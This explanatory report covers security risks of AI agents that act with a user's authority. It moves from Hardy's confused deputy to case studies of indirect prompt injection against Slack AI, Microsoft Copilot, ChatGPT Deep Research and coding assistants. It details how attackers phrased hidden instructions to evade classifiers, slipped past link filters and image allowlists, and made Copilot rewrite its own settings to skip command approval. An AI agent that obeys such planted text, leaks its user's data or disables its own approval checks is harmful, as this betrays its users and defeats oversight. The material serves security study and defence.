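# Enterprise, coding and browser agents that act with a user's authority: the attack surface

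## How an AI agent comes to hold its user's authority

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions. The tools may include web search, a mailbox, a command line, a browser or business software such as a customer database. Since 2023, companies and individuals have connected agents to their own accounts. Such an agent works with delegated authority, which means that it uses a person's access rights in that person's name. When it sends an email for an employee, the recipient sees the employee's address, and the mail server applies the employee's permissions.

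Giving an agent its user's authority creates a security problem because the agent also reads text written by strangers. A web page, an incoming email or a comment in a code file can contain an instruction, and the model may follow it. Whoever wrote the instruction can then use authority that the user never gave them. Computer scientists studied the misuse of borrowed authority decades before language models existed, and much of their vocabulary still applies to agents.

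### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers put a program around it. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program ends the loop.

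Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

where *f* is the model, *p* the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the record of all earlier actions and their results, *M*ₜ a memory that lasts across sessions, and *aₜ* the next action. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. Their running example is a cooking assistant whose user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches for recipes, asks the user to pick one, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Siu and colleagues count the user and the pantry database as authenticated sources and recipe blogs as unauthenticated ones. Text from all of them can enter the record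 that determines the next action.

That record can become very long. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and that the prompt grows with the conversation. A sentence the agent read early can therefore affect an action much later, and a user who looks only at the final answer sees little of what happened in between.

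The model does not need to hold any password, because the surrounding program can keep the credentials and attach them to whatever call the model writes. The program then holds the rights, but the model's output determines how they are used.

### Four routes to delegated authority

The first route is a signed-in browser. When a person signs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, which attaches it to later requests to that site. This signed-in state is called a session. An agent that operates the browser clicks and types inside the session, so its requests carry the same cookie as the person's. The agent can do whatever the person can do on every site where they are signed in. It can also carry information between those sites in ways that web pages cannot, because the browser's same-origin policy stops a page from one site from reading or changing pages from another.

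An OAuth grant is narrower, at least in principle. The user approves a list of permissions, such as reading mail or editing a calendar, and the service issues a token, a string that the application presents with each request in place of the user's password. Many connectors, which let an agent read from or act in another service, work this way. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for attaching tools to models. The token limits the agent to the approved permissions, but these tend to be broad. Permission to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox, even if the task concerns only one message.

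A coding agent on a developer's own machine inherits the developer's rights. The developer starts it from a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and the operating system runs it under the developer's account unless someone has set up a restriction. The agent can then open every file the developer can. Those files often include stored keys for cloud services, code repositories and databases, so the agent can reach systems well beyond the machine. It gets these rights without any consent screen listing them.

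Finally, an administrator may create a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. An agent that sorts customer requests overnight, with no employee signed in, would typically run on one. The account's rights come from the organisation and may exceed those of the person who asks the agent for something.

The routes also differ in who is accountable for the result. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and call it the unit of accountability. When an agent acts through a session, a user's token or a developer's shell, the principal is normally the human user. A log that records only the principal will show the user's name whether the user chose the action, the agent chose it, or a stranger's text led the agent to take it.

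### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features its customers used, so the compiler wrote these to a file named STAT in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX.

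The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

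Hardy was interested in how hard it was to say which part had failed. The compiler could not reject every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. It could not reject files in SYSX either, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access there. A check for BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff added the licence.

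Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who ran it gave it one set of rights, and its licence gave it another. The licence was meant for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that holds authority from one party and is led by another to misuse it.

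*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the general term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix function that opens a file. The calling program gives a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account under which the program runs. A browser session works in much the same way, since the browser sends the cookie with a request regardless of what led to it. An OAuth token is a partial exception because the surrounding program selects a token for each service, but within that service the same token covers every request, including harmful ones.

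Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. That helped until some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it.

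The principle of least privilege is a simpler precaution, though it only limits the damage a confused deputy can do and doesn't prevent the confusion. Saltzer and Schroeder say that every program and every user should operate with the least set of privileges necessary for the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, STAT, but had a licence to write to all of them. If its licence had covered only STAT, BILL would not have been overwritten. As Hardy points out in an aside, though, a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the output file.

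### Instructions inside the data

Hardy's customer had to put a file name into a field reserved for file names, but an attacker who targets an agent can use almost any text the agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this technique indirect prompt injection: the attacker places instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve and never communicates with the model directly. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to find it, email someone whose assistant processes mail, or put a comment into a code package that developers import. The text can be invisible to a human reader, and a short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

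The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of a retrieved page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special markers may show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and whether the model treats them as boundaries depends on its training. Simon Willison, a software developer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent the database attack by sending the command and the typed text separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for commands.

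Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a list of tasks, so removing every instruction from retrieved content would not solve the problem, even if software could do it reliably. Siu and colleagues show that an identical request to delete a file can be legitimate in one setting and an attack in another. They therefore define indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A filter that checks only the wording of an instruction cannot determine whether either condition is met.

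The 2023 experiments demonstrated attacks but did not measure how often they succeed. Greshake and colleagues built test applications on OpenAI models, with simulated tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts in an address book and storing notes. In one test, an incoming email caused the model to read the address book and forward the malicious message to the contacts, making the message a form of computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the injected text in its notes and behaved normally after a reset, but the attacker regained control when the user asked the model to read the notes.

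They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions hidden in the page's code led it to press the user for their real name and offer a link that would send the name to the attacker. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain prompts, but not when the same prompts arrived inside a page. Injection was also possible with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed, but it was very sensitive to context and lost much of its effect inside larger applications. What an attacker could achieve depended heavily on the tools each system had. An attacker could use Bing Chat to mislead its user, and the simulated mail assistant to send mail.

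This also limits how far Hardy's remedy applies to agents. In his design, a programmer decides in advance which capability goes with which kind of output, whereas in an agent the model chooses while it runs, based on text that may include the attacker's. A compromised agent, one carrying out an attacker's instructions, can select the wrong capability as easily as it can write the wrong file name. Capabilities still restrict the agent to what someone has given it, so it matters how many capabilities it holds.

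### The attack surface

An agent's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can reach and exploit it.

1. Who can write what the agent reads?
2. What may the agent do?
3. Where can it send data?

The first question usually has a longer answer than users expect, since anyone who knows an email address can put a message in its inbox. The third covers obvious channels, such as outgoing mail, and some that look harmless, such as a request to load an image, which can carry stolen text in the image's web address.

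Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. The third allows what security writers call exfiltration, the movement of data to a place that the attacker can read. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a user can apply the rule without understanding the model. Willison lists fourteen products in which the combination had proved exploitable, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browser agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

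Closing the route out doesn't make the model less likely to follow the injected instruction, and it doesn't prevent actions that do their harm inside the user's own systems. Siu and colleagues list deleting production data and redirecting funds to another account among an attacker's possible goals. Neither requires the attacker to receive any information, so an agent can fall outside the trifecta and still be dangerous. For such actions, the first two questions are enough.

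### A worked example of excess authority

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a shared document. A supplier who can also edit the document has added instructions for the agent in white text on a white background. The instructions are to find the prices rival suppliers have quoted, email them to an outside address and then delete the folder that held them.

Let *H* be the set of rights the agent holds during the task and *N* the set the task needs. If the agent works in the employee's full session, then

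*H* = {read the shared document, read the employee's other files, read the employee's mail, send mail, edit and delete files, change who can see a file}

*N* = {read the shared document}

The excess authority here, *H* minus *N*, is everything in *H* except its first member. The table shows what the supplier's line would do in three configurations if the model obeyed it completely.

| Rights the agent holds | Emailing the rival prices | Deleting the folder | Worst outcome |
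|---|---|---|---|
| None: the employee pastes the text into a chat window | Impossible | Impossible | A false summary, or a link to a fraudulent page |
| *N* only | Impossible | Impossible | The same |
| *H*, the full session | Succeeds | Succeeds | Confidential prices leak, files disappear, and the logs name the employee |

The first two rows match because under *N* the agent can read only a document that the supplier can already read. Deception is still possible in both, and it is a real harm. Greshake and colleagues, for example, got Bing Chat to produce wrong summaries and promote a phishing link. The second row also assumes that nobody has overlooked a right. If the chat window automatically loads images from any address the model writes, the agent could send out whatever the employee typed into the conversation, using a right that appears in neither set.

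In the third row, blocking outgoing messages would protect the prices but not the folder. Every difference between the second and third rows comes from *H* minus *N*, since the model, the document and the supplier's line are the same in both.

The calculation is simple here because the task is small. If the employee had asked the agent to summarise the document and email the summary to colleagues, *N* would include sending mail, and the supplier's line could make the agent misuse a right the task needs, much as Hardy's customer could have overwritten STAT. A vaguer request, such as telling the agent to deal with any requests in the document, makes the calculation harder still. Nobody can write down *N* until the agent has read the document, and the supplier helps decide what it contains.

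## Assistants that read company mail and documents, 2023 to 2026

Companies that connected language models to their own mail and files started from the assurance that the assistant searches with the permissions of the employee who asks, so it cannot show anyone a document they could not have opened themselves. This rule addresses a real risk, such as a junior employee asking for the board's papers, and it is easy to apply because the company can rely on its existing access rules.

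The assurance is sound only if the employee's question decides what the assistant looks for and only the employee receives the answer. Neither condition holds once an outsider can write into the same context. A stranger's email and a confidential contract both pass the permission check, because the employee may read both. The check does not determine whether text from the contract may go to the person who wrote the email. The assurance covered only what computer scientists call access control, which determines who may open a document, and not information flow control, which determines where its contents may go afterwards.

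### Early leaks, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins that linked ChatGPT to other services, including web pages and mailboxes. That May, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT copy information from the user's conversation into the address of an image. ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that lets the chat window display images. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent the information to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

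In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported a related leak in Slack AI, which answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel that nobody else can read. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posts an instruction in a public channel that has no other members. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, its search returns both the key and the attacker's instruction. Slack AI then displays a fake error message with a link to log in again, and the link's address contains the key. If the developer clicks the link, the key is sent to the attacker, who had no access to the private channel. In PromptArmor's test, the answer cited only the developer's private channel as its source.

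Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient. It replied that every member of a workspace can search public messages, whether or not they have joined the channel, and that this was "intended behavior". This was correct, but the leak did not depend on a wrong permission. Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published, according to SC World, which described the flaw as a way for insiders to phish their colleagues. Slack AI had also started to include uploaded files in its answers on 14 August. PromptArmor had not tested an attack through these files, but thought it highly likely that instructions hidden in an outsider's PDF would work as well.

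In some chat services, data could leak without the user clicking a link. Willison (2024) pointed out that Slack and Discord fetch any address in a message to preview its title and an image. If a chatbot with access to private data posts an address containing some of that data, fetching the preview sends that data out. Rehberger noted that an app posting to Slack can turn off these previews for its own messages.

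Also in August 2024, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In one, an email from outside the company changed the bank details that Copilot gave an employee who asked about a payment. The attacker didn't need to extract any data, because the harm would occur when the employee sent money to the wrong account.

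### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot disclose confidential data to an outsider. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack as a chain of steps, each of which defeats a separate safeguard.

The chain starts with an ordinary email, which could come from any address. Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of Copilot's model to detect and block injected instructions. Aim's researchers got past it by phrasing the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Business email is full of such requests, so little in the wording distinguished the attack from normal mail. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real injections are scarce.

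The email then had to reach the model. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. Retrieval systems commonly represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space where texts on similar subjects lie close together, and select the points nearest to the question. A short email is a single point, so it is retrieved for few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into many passages. Each passage had a heading on a routine office subject, such as leave or staff induction, and repeated the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

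Once the instructions were in the context, they directed the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with Copilot in place of the compiler. Willison (2025) doubted that the pattern was new or needed its own term.

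Microsoft also filtered external links out of Copilot's answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed a second form that gives the address separately, further down. At this point the researchers had a working attack that needed one click from the employee.

They removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link, again in the form that the filter overlooked. The browser would try to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. But Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images from, and the attacker's server was not on it, so the browser would block the image.

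The list of allowed domains included many Microsoft domains, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found a SharePoint function that did so, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams function for previewing web content worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text. The researchers could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source by adding a line that asked the recipient, for compliance reasons, never to refer to it.

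EchoLeak is a zero-click attack in the sense that the employee does nothing beyond using Copilot normally. It requires them to ask a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. The attack can then leak anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any passages retrieved for the answer.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, rates the vulnerability as critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, so customers did not have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA classed the technical impact as total, judged that the attack could be automated, and recorded no exploitation.

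Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says in its questions and answers that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email, and it attributes the widespread exposure to the default configuration. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped the attack at its first step, but it would also have kept Copilot from helping with messages from customers or suppliers.

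### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

EchoLeak depended on the employee's browser to load an image. A few months later, researchers at the security company Radware showed that ChatGPT could send the data directly. They targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes gathering material and writing a report. A user could link it to Gmail through a connector and let it browse the web during the same task.

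Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins with an email containing instructions hidden from human readers, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asks for a report on the day's mail, the agent reads the hidden text too. It then finds an employee's name and address in another message and opens a URL that contains them. The user sees nothing on the screen, and the company's web gateway cannot block or record the request because it comes from OpenAI's servers.

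The researchers needed several attempts to develop the attack. The agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, whether they gave the instruction plainly or presented it as the user's own wish. When they told it to open the address with its browsing tool, it sometimes tried, but the request often failed. Telling it to retry helped, but it then sometimes left out the data. The version that worked described the address as part of a company compliance system and told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that runs the tools, so any check there covered only a harmless string. Radware reports that this version succeeded in all of its repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

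Gmail was the example, but Deep Research could also connect to calendars, shared drives, Teams, GitHub and customer databases, and outsiders can often put text into those too. For instance, a meeting invitation from a stranger can carry hidden text just as an email can.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would then open a URL only exactly as it had received it. The paper also describes how the researchers bypassed this rule. Their email supplied a separate URL for each letter, each digit and the space, and ChatGPT leaked the secret one character at a time by opening the matching URLs in order, unchanged.

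The rule had blocked one way of encoding information in a request, but the choice of request also carries information. Picking one of 37 addresses conveys log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits. A six-digit security code takes six requests. The researchers supplied a numbered set of addresses for each position to keep the characters in order.

ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores facts about the user for later chats. To keep memory apart from outside content, OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT from using it in a chat once that chat had used a connector. The researchers found that ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and use a connector afterwards. They wrote a file that, once a user shared it with ChatGPT, stored a rule in memory telling ChatGPT to look up a particular email from the attacker and carry out its instructions before answering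 any message. The attacker could change the instructions at any time by sending a new email.

In another version, ChatGPT sent the attacker the email addresses it found in the inbox, and the attacker's server mailed the same message to each address, much like the worm Greshake and colleagues built in 2023. The memory could also cause harm without a leak. When Radware altered a user's stored medical history, ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice.

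Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Two attacks on Microsoft's assistants in 2026 used a different entry point. The security company Varonis found that a link to Copilot could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened, as if the user had typed it. The attacker only had to send someone the link. Because it led to a genuine Microsoft website, the recipient had little reason to suspect it, and a filter for fraudulent links was unlikely to flag it.

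Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) applied this to Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive information from only the first web request, so the researchers had Copilot do everything twice, and the second request went through intact. Each reply from the attacker's server could contain the next instruction, such as to send the user's location and then a summary of their last conversation. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed these later instructions. The attack could continue after the user closed the chat because their session stayed valid.

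Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports. The full attack did not affect companies using the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, reports that the link technique used in the attack's first step also worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function, to the researchers' surprise.

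A SearchLeak link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser treat the answer as plain text rather than web page content, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image immediately, which sent out the subject line before the safeguard applied.

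The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When Bing's search-by-image function receives the address of a picture, Bing's servers fetch the picture. The browser sent a request to Bing, which then passed the subject line to the attacker's server.

A stolen subject line can help an attacker take over another account, because many services put one-time security codes there. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own severity scale. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft gave it 6.5 on the industry's ten-point scale because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was necessary. Microsoft patched the flaw,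 and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that attackers were exploiting it when it was disclosed.

### How over-shared files enlarge the loss

In many companies, employees can open far more files than they know about. Someone shares a folder with the whole company for one project and never withdraws the permission, or saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that was already open to everyone. This may do little damage for years, because nobody thinks to look. An assistant that searches everything its user can open removes that protection. The user may see the spreadsheet in an answer to an unrelated question, and an attacker who controls what the assistant searches for may find it too.

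SearchLeak gave an attacker control over Copilot's search. Varonis points out that Copilot works with the user's full permissions, so the attacker in effect inherits them. Varonis lists salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans among the files at risk, but the demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email. With EchoLeak the attacker had less control over the search, because the employee's question largely determined which documents entered the context. Wide permissions still mattered, since they increased the number of sensitive files that an innocent question might bring up.

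They also increase the number of people through whom an attacker can reach a file. Suppose that an attack on any one employee's assistant has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others, and that a successful attack finds every file the employee can open. If *n* employees can open a file and the attacker targets all of them, the chance that it leaks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)*ⁿ*

For a salary file that five payroll staff can open, this chance is about 5 percent. If 500 employees can open the file, it is over 99 percent. The numbers are invented, and real attacks would not be independent, because a flaw in Copilot exposes all its users at once. Even so, when a company shares a file with every employee, an attack on any one of them can expose it.

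Correcting permissions is therefore worthwhile, and the administrators' advice in WinBuzzer is to limit the stores that the assistant can reach. But correcting permissions would not have stopped any of these attacks. The developer's Slack channel was correctly restricted to a single member. An employee's mailbox must stay open to that employee, and it holds security codes, personnel letters and confidential correspondence.

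### Single outlets or the underlying condition

The attacks have more in common than their separate names suggest.

| Attack | Entry point | Authority used | Outlet | Clicks needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Message in a public channel | Employee's access to private channels | Link in the answer | One | Patch announced the day after publication |
| EchoLeak (2025) | Email | Employee's Microsoft 365 permissions | Image, fetched through Teams | None | Server-side fix, May 2025 |
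| ShadowLeak (2025) | Email | User's Gmail connector | Web request from OpenAI's servers | None | Fix, early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (2026) | Email, or a file for the lasting version | User's connectors and ChatGPT's memory | Choice among ready-made addresses | None by email; the user must share the file | Fix, 16 December 2025 |
| Reprompt (2026) | Link containing a prompt | User's Copilot Personal session | Repeated web requests | One | Patch, January 2026 |
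| SearchLeak (2026) | Link containing a prompt | Employee's Microsoft 365 permissions | Image, fetched through Bing | One | Patch, June 2026 |

Every attack in the table has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The way out changed from one attack to the next, in some cases because the vendor had closed the previous one.

Microsoft fixed particular routes by which data could leak, and Bing is the clearest sign of this. Ravia's 2025 account of EchoLeak reproduces the list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images, which includes Bing. EchoLeak had shown that this policy fails if any listed domain will fetch outside addresses on request. A year later Bing was still on the list and still fetched them. Similarly, after OpenAI introduced a rule against altering addresses, Radware got around it just by encoding the data differently.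 In January 2026 The Hacker News published a list of assistants with injection flaws that leak data. It includes Slack AI, even though Slack had patched it in August 2024, along with Notion AI, Superhuman (an email assistant) and Google's Gemini Enterprise, where an attacker could hide instructions in a shared document or a calendar invitation. Researchers found similar leaks in Salesforce's and ServiceNow's workflow agents, which run on stored credentials.

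The outlet is a good place to start because it is a specific piece of software that engineers can change and test, whereas nobody knows how to make a model ignore every injected instruction. A server-side fix protects all customers at once, and data that cannot leave stays secret even when the model has followed the attacker's text. But closing every outlet is difficult, because any feature that fetches something from an outside address may be one, and ZombieAgent worked without the model composing an address. A vendor could stop the assistant from contacting outside servers altogether, as OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode partly does, but a research tool that cannot open web pages is of limited use.

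Vendors have also tried to keep external content out of the assistant's answers, for example with the setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral propose a more flexible version in which the assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses external ones only when the user asks. An email from an unknown sender would then never contribute to an answer about an internal project, and EchoLeak would fail even if the assistant still had ways to send data out. They did not test this or any of their other proposals.

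Their remedy suits EchoLeak better than the later attacks. The user in ShadowLeak had asked for a report on the day's email, which included the attacker's message, and the employee data was in the same inbox. The task did not require permission to open an address from one of the emails. With Reprompt and SearchLeak, the attacker's words arrived as the user's own prompt, so labelling emails as external would have made no difference. Copilot could instead have filled in the prompt and waited for the user to press Enter, although some users would have pressed it without reading the prompt.

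OpenAI's separation of memory from connectors was also aimed at the condition, since it limited which sources could be used together in one conversation. It failed because OpenAI enforced it in only one order, an error that a vendor can correct. Vendors publish few details of their repairs, so Microsoft and OpenAI may have made deeper changes than the researchers reported. If Microsoft did so after EchoLeak, those changes did not stop Varonis from getting an employee's email out of Copilot a year later.

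## Coding assistants with a developer's shell and credentials, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who attacked Copilot and ChatGPT spent much of their effort finding a way to send data out. This is much easier with a coding assistant, because it can usually run commands, and one command can send a file to any server the machine can reach. The assistant can also install software, delete files and start other programs, so an attacker who controls it can do most of what the developer could do at the keyboard.

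Researchers carried out most of the attacks below as demonstrations on their own machines and accounts, but two were real compromises. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, and in February 2026 an unknown person published an altered version of the coding assistant Cline. Both reached developers who simply installed a program they already used.

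### What the assistant inherits

Some coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code, work inside a code editor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also run in a terminal. Both kinds normally have the developer's permissions. They can typically reach cloud keys, SSH keys for connecting to servers, passwords and API keys in projects' .env files, and tokens for GitHub, where many companies store their code.

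Some developers also have permission to publish software packages. JavaScript developers download packages of ready-made code from npm, a public registry, and a package's maintainer can release a new version with a token. Anyone who copies that token can release a version that runs their own code on the computers of everyone who installs it.

An assistant that runs on a vendor's servers has less access to the developer's personal files but still needs credentials. The security company Rapid7 describes a flaw in the cloud version of the code editor Cursor that let a web page run code inside the agent's session. An attacker could then reach the session's files, repositories, environment variables and credentials, including GitHub access tokens. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026.

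Attackers can also gain a coding assistant's access by taking over the account that controls it. On 25 July 2026, three researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees by combining a flaw in image-processing software with one in OpenAI's sign-in system. To prove their access without reading anything confidential, they used an employee's Codex to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's internal repository (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). They did not need to inject any instructions because the stolen account already controlled an agent with access to the code.

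### Working material as a way in

A README file explains how to install and run a project, usually with commands to copy. An issue is a bug report or request, and anyone can post one on a public repository. A dependency is a package that a project uses, and it may include its own documentation and a script that runs during installation. A coding assistant has to read such material to do its job, and strangers write much of it.

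An MCP server, the program at the other end of a connector, describes each of its tools in text that goes into the model's context but that the user may never see. A malicious server can add instructions to this text, a technique security researchers call tool poisoning.

READMEs routinely include instructions to run commands, which would be suspicious in an email. The command to install a malicious package may differ from a legitimate one only in the package's name. The model also cannot judge the package by reading its code if the installation script runs first.

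### Settings that the agent can change

Copilot was supposed to ask the developer before running a command. But in mid-2025 it could write to project files without asking, including one where a setting could turn off the approvals.

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which a comment in a source file tells Copilot to add a line to the project's settings. VS Code applies the change immediately, and Copilot then runs the attacker's command without asking the user. Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could start any program. Hiding the instructions in invisible text also worked, but less reliably, and models often refused to follow them.

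The earlier calculation of excess authority was based on an agent's rights staying the same during a task, but Copilot could add to its own. Rehberger found other files with a similar effect, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. He also pointed out that if a developer used two agents in the same project, one could change the other's configuration.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released a fix in August. Two other researchers had found it independently. In the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773 (MITRE, 2025), CISA rated the technical impact as total and recorded no exploitation. Rehberger had warned that an attacker could turn the flaw into a virus that copied its instructions into a developer's other projects, but this remained hypothetical, and CISA judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

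Ari Marzouk, one of the researchers who had independently found the flaw, later bypassed Microsoft's fix. In a November 2025 post, which the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces, he linked this bypass to a second Microsoft fix, CVE-2025-64660, and announced a larger publication called IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs.

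In the IDEsaster survey of December 2025, Marzouk reported more than thirty flaws in AI coding tools, including Copilot and Cursor, and said that every product he tested was vulnerable. The attacks combine an injected instruction, an agent that can write files, and an editor feature that reacts to what those files contain. For example, a settings file may name the program that the editor runs to check code. If the agent changes that entry, the editor runs the attacker's program. In another attack, the agent writes a data file that links to a format definition on the web. The editor fetches the link automatically, and its address can contain stolen text, as the image addresses did in EchoLeak.

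These editor features are much older than the agents, and they were reasonably safe while a person decided what went into the files. To close this route by blocking particular files, a vendor has to identify every file that can trigger an action, including files used by extensions it did not write. Marzouk's bypass shows how easily a vendor can miss one. His count covers flaws and does not measure how many developers were attacked.

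Rehberger's preferred remedy was for a person to approve every file change before it takes effect. This would have blocked the first step of the Copilot attack only if the developer recognised the new line as dangerous. GitHub's own tests also suggest that users still have an important role. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model he tested.

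### From a public issue to private repositories

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which all the software worked as its developers intended. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues, open files and create pull requests with the user's permissions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test user with one public repository, containing a Pacman game, and several private ones.

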